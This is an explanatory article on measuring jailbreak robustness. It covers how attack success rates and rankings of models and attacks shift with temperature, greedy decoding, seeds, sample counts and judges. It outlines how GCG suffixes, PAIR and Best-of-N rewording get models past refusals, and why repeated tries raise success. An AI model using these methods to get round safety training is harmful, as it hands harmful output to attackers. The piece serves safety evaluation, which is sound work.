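# How much jailbreak robustness rankings depend on sampling settings and evaluation seeds

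## What an attack success rate measures

Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to answer such a request anyway, usually by rewording it or surrounding it with other text. Researchers rank both jailbreaks and models by attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests in a test set for which the attack succeeds. A model with an ASR of 5% looks safer than one with 40%, while an attack looks stronger the higher its ASR.

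The rate also depends on how random the tester lets the model's word choices be, how many answers the tester draws for each request, and who or what judges whether an answer is harmful. Even with these settings fixed, a second run can give a different rate, because the model usually picks its words partly at random. These factors can swap the order of two models or two attacks only if they change some rates more than others. Such a swap is called a ranking reversal, and where one can happen, the published order partly reflects the test settings.

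### One request on its way through a test

A harmful request, such as one for a phishing email to steal passwords, normally comes from a public set, and three sets are common in this literature. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvBench, which has 500 harmful instructions. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 510, of which 110 come with an image. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has 100 requests in ten categories, and a little under half of the requests come from older sets.

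An attack method then turns the request into the text sent to the target model, the model under test. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which comes from the same paper as AdvBench, adds a string of odd-looking characters to the end of the request and uses the internals of an open model to adjust the string step by step until a compliant answer becomes likely. PAIR, from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), has a second language model write a prompt, read the target's reply and try again. Best-of-N, from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), repeatedly makes random changes to the request's spelling and capitalisation until the target complies with one version.

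Before the target model receives this text, software puts the system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model) in front of it and wraps everything in a chat template, the format and special markers that show who is speaking. The model reads the result as one string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Two testers who use the same attack on the same model may therefore send it different strings. *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) lists templates and system messages among the details that papers often fail to state clearly.

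The model writes its response one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the response so far, and the software picks one. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a prompt has a distribution of possible responses, which may include both refusals and non-refusals. Generation stops when the model finishes or reaches a length limit, which is also a setting. HarmBench allows 512 tokens and JailbreakBench allows 150. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the limit could move success rates by up to 30% under the keyword-based scoring used in earlier work.

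The last step is to judge the response. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another model with written instructions. It returns either a verdict or a harm score, which the tester turns into a verdict with a cut-off. The tester repeats the whole process for every request in the set and reports the share of successes. On a set of 100 requests, one changed verdict moves the rate by one percentage point.

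### Temperature, greedy decoding and seeds

Go back to the moment when the model starts its answer to the phishing request, and pretend that only three tokens are possible: "Sorry", "Sure" and "Subject", the last being how an email might begin. The model gives each token a score z, say 2, 1 and 0. The software divides the scores by the temperature T and converts them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

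| Temperature | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Subject" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most probable tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, always takes the most probable token. (The formula is undefined at T = 0, but it approaches greedy decoding as T shrinks.) Top-k and top-p remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. At temperature 1, a top-p of 0.9 would remove "Subject" here, since the probabilities of the other two tokens add up to 91%.

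At temperature 1, this model begins with something other than "Sorry" one time in three, but a tester who uses greedy decoding will never see this. The first token doesn't determine whether the attack succeeds, since a model can begin with "Sure" and still refuse a sentence later. Greedy decoding can also make an attack look more reliable than it is. If "Sure" had been the most likely first token by a small margin, greedy decoding would have produced it every time.

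Greedy decoding is nonetheless the usual choice. Mazeika and colleagues use it to save effort, and JailbreakBench uses it so that others can reproduce the results. But deployed chatbots mostly use sampling, so *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) describes the near-exclusive focus on greedy decoding in jailbreak research as a blind spot.

When the software samples, it uses a random number generator, and the seed is the number that starts it. On the same system, a draw should come out the same unless the seed changes. The attack can also depend on a seed. GCG, the attack from Zou and colleagues, tries random token replacements, so two runs with different seeds can produce different suffixes. Test results can therefore vary between runs even when the target model uses greedy decoding.

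### Two rates under one name

An attack success rate can be calculated per response or per request. Suppose a tester sends one attack prompt for each of four requests and draws five responses to each prompt. The judge finds five harmful responses for one request, one each for two others, and none for the last. The attack success rate is 35% if it is the share of responses that are harmful (7 of 20), and 75% if it is the share of requests that got at least one harmful response (3 of 4).

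Seven of the 20 responses are harmful, which gives 35%. This estimates the one-response rate (ASR@1), the rate to expect when the tester draws and judges a single response per request. Drawing five and averaging makes the estimate steadier without changing what it estimates. But three of the four requests produced at least one harmful response, which gives 75%. That is the any-of-k rate (ASR@k), here with k = 5:

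ASR@k = (number of requests with at least one harmful response among k) / (number of requests)

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give the same definition in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* and stress that it is a share of requests, not of responses. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a stricter count, in which a prompt is successful only if all k evaluations come out harmful. The success rate in the example would then be 25%.

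Researchers publish both the one-response rate and the any-of-k rate as "attack success rate", sometimes in the same table. Zou and colleagues tested GPT-4 with greedy decoding and one response. For Google's PaLM-2, they kept the default temperature of 0.9, drew eight responses and counted a success if any of them was harmful. With the same suffix, their table lists 29.1% for GPT-4 and 36.1% for PaLM-2. The paper's text states the difference in method, but a reader who looks only at the table will conclude that PaLM-2 was easier to break, even though the attack had eight tries against PaLM-2 and one against GPT-4. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) also mixes the two rates in one column. It lists three attacks on GPT-4 by their average success over five samples (84%, 76% and 74%), then a combined attack at 97%, which was counted as successful if any sample succeeded.

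The response budget is the number of target-model responses an attack may draw for each request, and it is a separate setting from temperature. Chao, Robey and colleagues ran PAIR's target models at temperature 0, but the attack could still send up to 90 different prompts per request and needed only one to succeed. GCG ran about 256,000 candidate evaluations per request and then, in its usual form, drew a single response. PAIR therefore had more responses judged, although GCG used more computation.

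### Rates that estimate the same quantity

A published attack success rate estimates the probability that a certain kind of attack, under certain conditions, succeeds on a certain kind of request. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two rates can help show which model is safer, or which attack is stronger, only if their estimands are comparable and each rate measures its own estimand well.

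Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical trial as an analogy. If more patients were alive after two years on a new drug than after three years on an old one, that would not show that the new drug is better. A larger trial or narrower error bars would not help, because the two survival rates measure different things. They find the same mismatch in a well-known jailbreak comparison, which used the best of 392 responses for one method but a single response for GCG.

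Inconsistent terminology makes it hard to tell which quantity a paper reports. Chouldechova and colleagues list six quantities that papers call ASR and note that no standard names exist. They call the any-of-k rate "Top-1 of K", which is easy to confuse with ASR@1 but means nearly the opposite. Other authors use "Top-1" for the success rate of the single best prompt template across all requests.

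Chouldechova and colleagues argue that using an identical procedure for every model is neither enough for a valid comparison nor always necessary. It is not enough because a judge may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's. Whether it is necessary depends on the claim being tested. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, sampled from the open models Llama 2 and Vicuna at temperature 0.8 and from Qwen3 at 0.6. To compare how the three products behave as shipped, testers should run each at its own shipped setting, but a difference in temperature confounds a comparison of their safety training.

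### Models, attacks and defences

Target models are ranked by how rarely a fixed set of attacks succeeds against them, and attack methods by how often they succeed against a fixed set of models. Evidence that one of these rankings is fragile does not show that the other is. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the judge, one attack fell from first place among eight to last. But Vicuna had the highest overall attack success rate of their three models under every judge they tried, so they limit their claim about reversals to attack methods.

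Defences, such as filters placed around a model, need a separate ranking, which depends heavily on the attack. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues tested five defences, including SmoothLLM, which queries the model with ten randomly altered copies of the prompt, and Erase-and-Check, which deletes parts of the prompt and runs a safety check on what remains. On Vicuna, the GCG attack succeeded on 4% of requests against SmoothLLM and 17% against Erase-and-Check. The order reversed with the PAIR attack, which succeeded on 55% against SmoothLLM and 0% against Erase-and-Check. The tests reused prompts that the attacks had found on the undefended model, so these rates are only a lower bound on what an attacker who adapts to the defence could achieve.

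### What the tester wants to know

Which rate to report depends on what the tester is trying to find out, and there are at least three reasonable things to want.

The one-response rate measures how often an ordinary user would get a harmful response in a single try, provided that the tester uses the product's actual sampling settings. Hughes and colleagues sent each of 159 HarmBench requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, with no attack, and one request (0.6%) succeeded.

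An attack success rate can also measure what a persistent attacker can get. The any-of-k rate is the right one for this, but it means little unless k is reported. With Best-of-N, the rate on the same model and requests rose from 0.6% to 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, because the attacker kept altering the wording and asking again. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, only about 20% of the new responses were harmful, but that hardly matters to an attacker who needs only one answer.

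The remaining question is what happens somewhere among millions of conversations, most of them with people who are not attacking anything. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets hold hundreds to thousands of requests, while deployed models process billions a day. They start from the probability p_i that one sampled response to request i is harmful, and define the aggregate risk over n requests as the chance of at least one harmful response:

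1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

If every p_i were one in a million, a test of 1,000 requests would have a 0.1% chance of producing at least one failure, while a million conversations would have a 63% chance. A test can therefore measure an ASR of zero even when at least one failure is likely across a million conversations.

Jones and colleagues also define the worst-query risk, which is the largest p_i among the n requests, and the behaviour frequency, which is the share of requests whose p_i exceeds some threshold. The distinction matters because a model that fails rarely on every request can have the same aggregate risk as one that fails reliably on a few, yet need quite different repairs. A tester cannot estimate any of these measures from one request, however carefully it is measured. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compares harmful requests with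 25 rewordings of each and finds that small changes in wording can shift the probability of harm even when the meaning stays the same. But estimates from many requests together accurately approximated the risk on untested requests.

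## How repeated attempts change the rate and can reverse a ranking

Take one harmful request, and suppose the target model gives a harmful answer with probability p each time someone sends it. A single try fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, the chance is about 40% over 50 tries and 99% over 500.

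A test set contains many requests, each with its own p. The any-of-k rate for R requests is the average of their separate chances:

ASR@k = (1/R) Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues derive both formulas in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). For k = 1, the average is the mean of the p's. For larger k, putting the mean p into the one-request formula overstates the rate whenever the requests have different p's. If a model always answers one of four requests and never answers the other three, the mean p is 25%. The one-request formula then gives 68% for four tries, but the true rate is still 25% because repeating a request never changes the result.

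### Two models that trade places

Suppose model A always answers 10% of the requests in a test set and never answers the rest. On each attempt, model B has a 3% chance of answering any given request, and its most probable response is always a refusal.

| Responses per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, greedy | 10% | 0% |
| 1, sampled | 10% | 3% |
| 3, sampled | 10% | 8.7% |
| 4, sampled | 10% | 11.5% |
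| 10, sampled | 10% | 26% |
| 50, sampled | 10% | 78% |

B looks safer when the attacker gets three or fewer responses, but A looks safer when the attacker gets four or more.

Two models can also have the same rate after one response per request but different rates after several. If model C answers each request with probability 10%, its expected rate after one response is 10%, the same as A's. After ten responses, A's rate is still 10%, but C's is 65%.

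A and C are the two extremes. For a model with one-response rate m, the any-of-k rate ranges from m, when every p is either 0 or 1, to 1 − (1 − m)^k, when every request has the same p. For a given m, a wider spread of p generally means the rate grows more slowly with k. With two responses the relation is exact: ASR@2 = 2m − m² − Var(p), where Var(p) is the variance of p across requests.

The upper limit gives a quick check on a published ranking. Suppose one model has a one-response rate of 5% and another has 40%. The safer-looking model's rate cannot exceed the other's until k = 10, when its upper limit reaches 40.1%. A large gap in one-response rates therefore prevents a reversal at small budgets, but a gap of a few points does little to prevent one.

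Chouldechova and colleagues measured this kind of divergence by changing only the decoding settings. They sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings and drew 49 responses per request under each. The one-response rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature. A higher temperature lowered p for many requests and raised it from zero for others. These changes roughly cancelled in the mean, but the any-of-49 rate rose because requests whose p was no longer zero had 49 chances to succeed.

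The ranking of attack methods can also reverse with more attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, had the higher one-response rate. Best-of-N had overtaken it by 15 attempts and led 92.6% to 75.2% after 1,000.

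### Why the hardest requests decide the order

For a single request, the chance that it has survived every attempt shrinks exponentially. With p = 10%, it is 35% after ten tries and 0.003% after a hundred. Averages over a whole test set usually improve much more slowly. Hughes and colleagues found that their Best-of-N results roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR@k) ≈ a · k^(−b)

Schaeffer and colleagues explain how the two patterns are compatible. Requests with a high p succeed early, leaving those with a very low p, which take far longer. The average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), and under mild conditions only then. Once most requests have succeeded, −log(ASR@k) nearly equals the share still unbroken. With an exponent of 0.5, the attacker would then need four times as many responses to halve that share.

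They checked the explanation on Hughes and colleagues' data for several models. Most of the models had the expected concentration of requests near p = 0. Llama 3 8B did not, and the attack succeeded on every request to it within the budget. Its any-of-k rate rose faster than any power law.

A one-response test is least informative about requests that rarely produce a harmful answer. If the chance per try is 0.1% for one request and 0.001% for another, neither is likely to produce a harmful answer in such a test. After 1,000 tries, the chances of at least one harmful answer are 63% and 1%. Two models could therefore have nearly identical one-response results but very different results against an attacker who tries many times.

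### What greedy decoding misses, and what it exaggerates

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, make the formal case against testing with greedy decoding. They call p the harmful mass of a prompt, meaning the total probability of all its harmful responses. A greedy test looks at one response and records either 0 or 1. If that response is safe, the test records no risk at all, whatever p is, and they call the unrecorded p the hidden tail mass. When the greedy answer is safe and p is at least ε, the greedy test understates the any-of-k risk for that prompt by at least

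1 − (1 − ε)^k

For ε = 1% and k = 16, that is 15 percentage points.

They then sort prompts into three groups. A prompt is robustly safe if the greedy answer and all k sampled answers are safe, a concealed risk if the greedy answer is safe but at least one sample is harmful, and a deterministic failure if the greedy answer itself is harmful. Their "illusion index" is the share of the any-of-k rate that the greedy test misses:

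(ASR@k − greedy ASR) / ASR@k

The index is 0 for model A and 1 for model B.

For seven open models and eight responses, Joshi and colleagues list indices from 0.20 for Phi-2 to 0.89 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and they conclude that the illusion grows with capability. The table supports this less well than it seems to, because the gap between the greedy and eight-sample rates is almost constant, at 25 to 27 points, for the five models with the lowest greedy rates. The index rises among them mainly because the same gap is divided by a smaller total. The caption refers to "our simulations", so it is safer to treat the figures as an illustration than as measurements. The seven models rank in exactly the same order under greedy decoding and eight samples, even though the rates change a lot.

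Greedy results can also hide a difference between models. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the plain harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. With 10,000 samples per request, the rates were 74.0% and 63.9%.

Greedy decoding can also overstate risk. A hypothetical model D gives a harmful greedy answer to 10% of requests. When its answers are sampled, 30% of the answers to those requests are harmful, and none of the answers to other requests are. An ordinary user who asks once therefore gets a harmful answer 3% of the time. Model B has the same one-response rate of 3% but a greedy rate of 0%, so the greedy test separates two models that are equally risky to someone who asks once.

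This can happen because a greedy answer may account for very little of the distribution. If a response has 100 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 95%, the whole response has a probability of 0.6%. The remaining 99.4% could in principle be nearly all refusals or nearly all harmful answers. Answers to the same request tend to resemble each other, so the greedy answer is some evidence about p, but it doesn't put a useful limit on it.

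Joshi and colleagues leave this case out by assuming that when the greedy answer is harmful, at least one of the k samples typically will be too, so every deterministic failure also counts towards the any-of-k rate. But if p were 5% for such a prompt, eight samples would include a harmful one only 34% of the time. The illusion index can also be negative, as it is for model D at k = 1. Chouldechova and colleagues' findings suggest that this can happen in practice, since p fell for many requests as they raised the temperature.

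Some of their charts also label the k = 1 curve as greedy evaluation, although the two are different tests. Sampling one response per request gives an estimate of the one-response rate that may be noisy but is correct on average. Greedy evaluation can overestimate or underestimate that rate, and repeating the test won't correct the error.

### How much a clean test rules out

A tester who switches from greedy decoding to sampling has to decide how many responses to draw. Suppose 20 draws for one request produce nothing harmful. If each draw has probability p of being harmful, the chance that all 20 are harmless is (1 − p)^20. This is 5% when p is 13.9%, so the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 14%. If p were that high, an attacker with 50 tries would succeed 99.9% of the time.

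Pooling many requests gives a tighter limit on the average p. If 100 requests get 20 clean draws each, the same reasoning limits their mean p to about 0.15%. Combined with the upper limit from the two-model example, this puts the any-of-20 rate at no more than 3%, but the any-of-1,000 rate could still be as high as 78%. The range is so wide because the calculation makes no assumption about how p varies between requests. Narrowing it requires more draws or a further assumption.

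### Estimating a large budget from a small one

The plug-in estimate replaces each p in the formula with c/n, where c is the number of harmful answers among n draws. It is too low on average because the formula rises less steeply as p grows. The error is worst for requests with no harmful answer so far, whose estimated rate stays at zero for any number of attempts.

When n is at least k, there is an exact correction, which Mark Chen and colleagues proposed in 2021 for tests of code-writing models. Consider every way to pick k of the n responses. The share of picks that contain at least one harmful response is

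1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This estimate is unbiased, so over many repeated tests it averages out to the true any-of-k chance. With one harmful answer in 20 and k = 10, it gives 50%, while the plug-in estimate gives 40%. But it can't be used to predict 1,000 attempts from 100, because no one can pick 1,000 responses out of 100.

Feng and colleagues get past that limit by assuming a shape for the distribution of p across requests. They use the Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. A small α piles requests up near p = 0, and a small β piles them up near p = 1. The tester draws n responses for each request and finds the α and β that make the observed counts of harmful answers most likely. This is a Beta–Binomial fit, and it allows for the noise in each count instead of treating c/n as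 the true p. For large k, the fitted curve gives

ASR@k ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · k^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The exponent α corresponds to b in the power law from Schaeffer and colleagues. A larger α means that the share of unbroken requests shrinks faster. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round.)

The version that worked best starts from the any-of-n rate already observed and uses only α to extend it:

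ASR@k ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/k)^α

Suppose 75% of requests have succeeded within 100 attempts and α is 0.37. After 1,000 attempts, the share that has never succeeded should be 25% × 0.1^0.37, or about 11%, so about 89% should have succeeded at least once.

To test the method, Feng and colleagues ran three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, with two judges and 159 HarmBench requests. They made 10,000 attempts per request for each of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, then predicted the any-of-1,000 rate from random subsets of 100 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the plug-in estimate. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 rows of results average 1.66.) The largest error was 6 points, and most errors were underestimates. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, just ten attempts per request were enough to predict the any-of-50 rate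 to within 0.25 points, while the plug-in estimate was off by almost 23.

An average error under two points can still reverse a ranking when the models are close. With Best-of-N and one of the judges, the true any-of-1,000 rates were 88.6% for GPT-4.1-mini and 88.0% for Llama. The method predicted 82.5% and 88.9%, reversing the order and widening the gap from 0.6 points to 6.4. The plug-in estimate was more than 20 points too low for both models but still ranked them correctly, because errors matter less to a ranking when they shift both rates in the same direction.

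The Beta shape passed statistical tests in nine of the 12 combinations. In the others, the fit was borderline or too many requests had p near 0 or near 1. A model like A, which never answers 90% of requests, would be a serious problem for the method, because under any Beta distribution the any-of-k rate eventually approaches 100%, whereas A's rate stays at 10%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that treats a share of requests as unbreakable, but a few hundred clean draws can't show whether a request has p = 0 or p = 0.01%. A forecast for a million attempts would depend almost entirely on which value the tester assumed.

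There is also the matter of where to spend a limited number of draws. With about 800 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues got an average error of 2.98 points from 80 requests with ten attempts each. It was about 3.4 points with 159 requests and five attempts each, and 3.5 with 40 requests and 20 each. At about 8,000 attempts, the choice made almost no difference. (The paper's table labels both totals ten times higher than its own figures imply.)

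*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) combines a Beta–Binomial fit with an uneven allocation of attempts across requests. For a simpler estimator, the number of draws per request that minimises the error is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), where p is the request's success rate per attempt and k is the number of attempts of interest. This peaks at p = 1/(2k), so a tester interested in 1,000 attempts should sample most heavily from requests that succeed about once in 2,000 tries. The tester doesn't know p and has to adjust the allocation as results come in. On synthetic data, this adaptive allocation did as well as or better than an even split, with the largest gains when most problems were easy and a few were very hard. On the real datasets, the benefit of the allocation was difficult to isolate.

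### Sampling from a less safe copy

If the tester has the model's weights, there is a way to estimate a very small p for a single request without assuming anything about the other requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. The tester alters the model's internal activations so that it refuses less often, draws responses from this altered copy, and corrects for the change:

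estimated p = (1/n) Σ_j h(x_j) · P_target(x_j) / P_altered(x_j)

Here h(x_j) is 1 if the judge finds response x_j harmful and 0 otherwise, and the fraction is the probability of that response under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If the original produces a particular harmful response once in 10,000 tries and the copy produces it once in ten, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a success.

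The copy has to stay close to the original. If it is harmful in ways the original almost never is, many of its responses will have negligible weight, and occasionally one will have a weight so large that it dominates the estimate. The method therefore blends the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or uses the copy to generate only the first few tokens and the original to generate the rest. It uses a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

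The test covered five open models and 313 requests from StrongREJECT, another public set of harmful requests. The team compared estimates from 1,000 weighted samples with counts from 10,000 ordinary ones. Most estimates closely matched the counts, and the method reached the same accuracy as ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

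The agreement is less reassuring for the rarest failures. When p is one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 ordinary samples contain no harmful answer, so the reference count is unreliable. The comparison also left out every request for which that count was zero, which removed more than four fifths of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. The method estimates one request's probability of harm under Phi-4 at five in a trillion, which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could confirm.

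This method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. The Beta–Binomial fit needs only the judge's verdicts.

### Forecasts for requests that nobody has tested

The estimates so far concern the requests in the test set. Jones and colleagues forecast the risk from new requests of the same kind, using the extreme upper end of the distribution of p, where the model is most vulnerable. If F(τ) is the share of requests whose p is no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

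1 − F(τ)^n

If one request in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, a test of 100 requests will probably include no such request, but 50,000 new requests have a more than 99% chance of including at least one. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, provides the curve for extending F beyond the largest values in the test.

Repeated sampling for every test request would have taken a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed, hand-picked harmful response as a stand-in for p. This is quick to calculate but leaves out every other harmful response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* replaces the stand-in with importance-sampling estimates. It reports accurate predictions for untested requests, using 30% of 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%. But the split appears to have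 been random across rewordings, so most requests would have had versions in both groups. Predicting the risk from entirely new requests is probably harder.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success and that earlier results don't affect later ones. These assumptions nearly hold by design for repeated sampling from one fixed prompt, as long as each attempt starts a new conversation with a fresh seed and the developer doesn't update the model in between.

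The assumption of a fixed p fails for attacks that adapt between attempts. PAIR rewrites its prompt based on the target's last reply, so its chance of success can change with every attempt. If a provider blocks an account after several suspicious requests, p drops to zero for later attempts from that account.

Reusing a prompt also affects the success rate over repeated attempts, even when the attack doesn't adapt to earlier responses. Suppose an attack writes a working prompt half the time. A working prompt succeeds on 40% of tries and any other prompt never does, so the one-response success rate is 20%. Ten attempts succeed at least once 89% of the time if each uses a new prompt, but only 50% of the time if they all use the same one. Two attack methods with the same one-response rate and the same response budget can therefore have very different success rates if they divide that budget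 differently between new prompts and repeated tries.

The existing checks are weak tests of this kind of dependence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that individual requests followed the exponential curve the formula predicts. But if they calculated those curves from the total number of successes per request, they would look exponential whatever order the successes came in. Feng and colleagues chose their small samples at random from the 10,000 attempts, which also removes information about their order. The errors they report show how well the method works with few samples, but provide little evidence about an attacker whose attempts depend on one another.

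A better check would keep the attempts in order and record which prompt produced each response. If harmful answers cluster around a few prompts or become more common as the run goes on, the tester should measure the any-of-k rate by repeating the full k-attempt attack several times. The tester should also check the judge's accuracy, because p in all these formulas is the probability of a recorded success, and even rare false positives add up over many attempts.

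## Experiments that repeat the same requests with new seeds and temperatures

Some verdicts would change if a tester sent the same requests again, but a single run doesn't show which ones. Larsen (2026) set out to count them in *The Instability of Safety*.

Larsen sent 876 harmful requests (491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench), with no attack added, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each. Each model responded to every request at four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1) with five seeds at each, which makes 20 responses per request from each model and 70,080 in total. Claude 3.5 Haiku classified each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

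With this judge, 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, got more than one verdict across the 20 settings, which Larsen calls a flip. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate rose from 27% to 32% when a second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the same responses, so the figures are hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used.

Larsen also gives each request a stability index, the share of its N responses that got the most common verdict:

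SSI = max(n_refuse, n_partial, n_comply) / N

One request for copyrighted text drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. To isolate the effect of the seed, Larsen calculated the index separately at each temperature. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge, the average index across the four models was 0.977 at temperature 0 and 0.942 at temperature 1. The share of requests with a flip among the five seeds rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1.

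The flip rate grows with the number of responses, much as the any-of-k rate does, so the figures for 20 settings and for five seeds can't be compared directly. The flip rate also counts changes between a refusal and a partial answer, which many tests would score alike. The average flip rate over the 20 settings drops from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial answers count as refusals, and to 17.8% if they count as compliance.

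Topic also matters a lot. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 100 of the 112 copyright requests had an index below 0.8, while none of the 15 about self-harm did. A test set with few copyright requests would probably look much steadier.

### What the flips do to a ranking

| Model | Refusals, all settings | Flips at temperature 0 | Flips at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
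| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

With Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge, Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B fell from second most stable to least stable as the temperature rose from 0 to 1, while Qwen 3 8B rose from least stable to second. This ranking measures stability rather than safety, so a model that complied with every harmful request would have a perfect stability index. Gemma was the most stable model and refused least often.

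Larsen lists each model's refusal rate only for all 20 settings together, so the table can't show whether the safety ranking also changes with temperature. The effect of a new seed can be estimated, though. At temperature 1, an average of 7.4% of Llama's verdicts on a request differed from the most common one. If the draws for different requests are independent, the standard deviation of Llama's overall refusal rate from one seed to the next is at most about 0.9 percentage points. It is this small even though nearly a quarter of the requests flipped, because flips in opposite directions mostly cancel. A new seed would not erase Qwen 3's 11-point lead, but it might change the order of Gemma and Llama, which are 0.8 points apart.

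A higher temperature didn't make the models comply more often. They fully complied least often at temperature 1, in 3.0% of responses. Larsen suspects that some high-temperature responses were too incoherent to count as help, but did not test this. A tester who looked only at the compliance rate would have called temperature 1 the safest of the four settings, even though verdicts were least stable there.

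### What three samples can settle

Larsen's paper recommends at least three samples per request in its conclusion. In the abstract of the latest version, from October 2026, the recommended number depends on the sampling settings: one sample under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at higher temperatures, and ten when a tester pools several temperatures.

The advice is based on how often a small sample gives the same majority verdict as a larger one. For Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.1 70B as judge, the verdict on one response matched the majority verdict on five for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. The majority verdict on three responses matched it for 99.7% and 94.8%, respectively. These figures somewhat overstate the agreement because the five responses include the three in the sample.

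A majority verdict describes what the model usually does, which can be misleading about jailbreak risk because an attacker needs only one success. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some request 20% of the time. Three samples have a 90% chance of producing a majority of safe answers, and a larger sample would make that verdict even more likely. Yet an attacker who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting a harmful answer. The three samples will include at least one harmful answer about half the time, but majority voting discards that information.

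Larsen also estimated how many tries such an attacker would need. The estimate covers the 454 of 3,504 combinations of model and request in which at least one of the 20 responses fully complied, and leaves out the other 87%. The median expected number of tries before the first success was two, which means that half of the included combinations succeeded on at least half of their tries. Many were requests that the model usually answered or came close to answering. Larsen nevertheless takes the result as evidence of a risk from requests that models usually refuse.

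### Why greedy decoding does not always repeat itself

In Larsen's experiment at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical responses to only 73.4% of requests and Qwen 2.5 7B to 17.6%, although a new seed should change nothing at that temperature.

The likely cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100 would round 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two 0.4s first, it would get 0.8, and then 100.8, which it would round to 101.

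A token's score depends on sums of thousands of terms. A graphics processor (GPU) splits these sums into parts and computes the parts in parallel. How it splits them can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests it is processing together. If the model is spread over several GPUs, the system also combines their partial sums, so the number of GPUs can change the result too.

The resulting differences are tiny, and the same token usually still ranks highest. But when two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can decide between them, and the rest of the response continues from a different word. If the tie is between "Sorry" and "Sure", the verdict may also change.

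At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5's wording varied for 82% of requests, but the verdict varied for only 9.2% (81 requests). The judge caused at least nine of those 81 flips by giving different verdicts on identical responses. Larsen could not run the same check for Qwen 3 or Gemma, so the judge may also account for part of Qwen 3's 12% flip rate at temperature 0.

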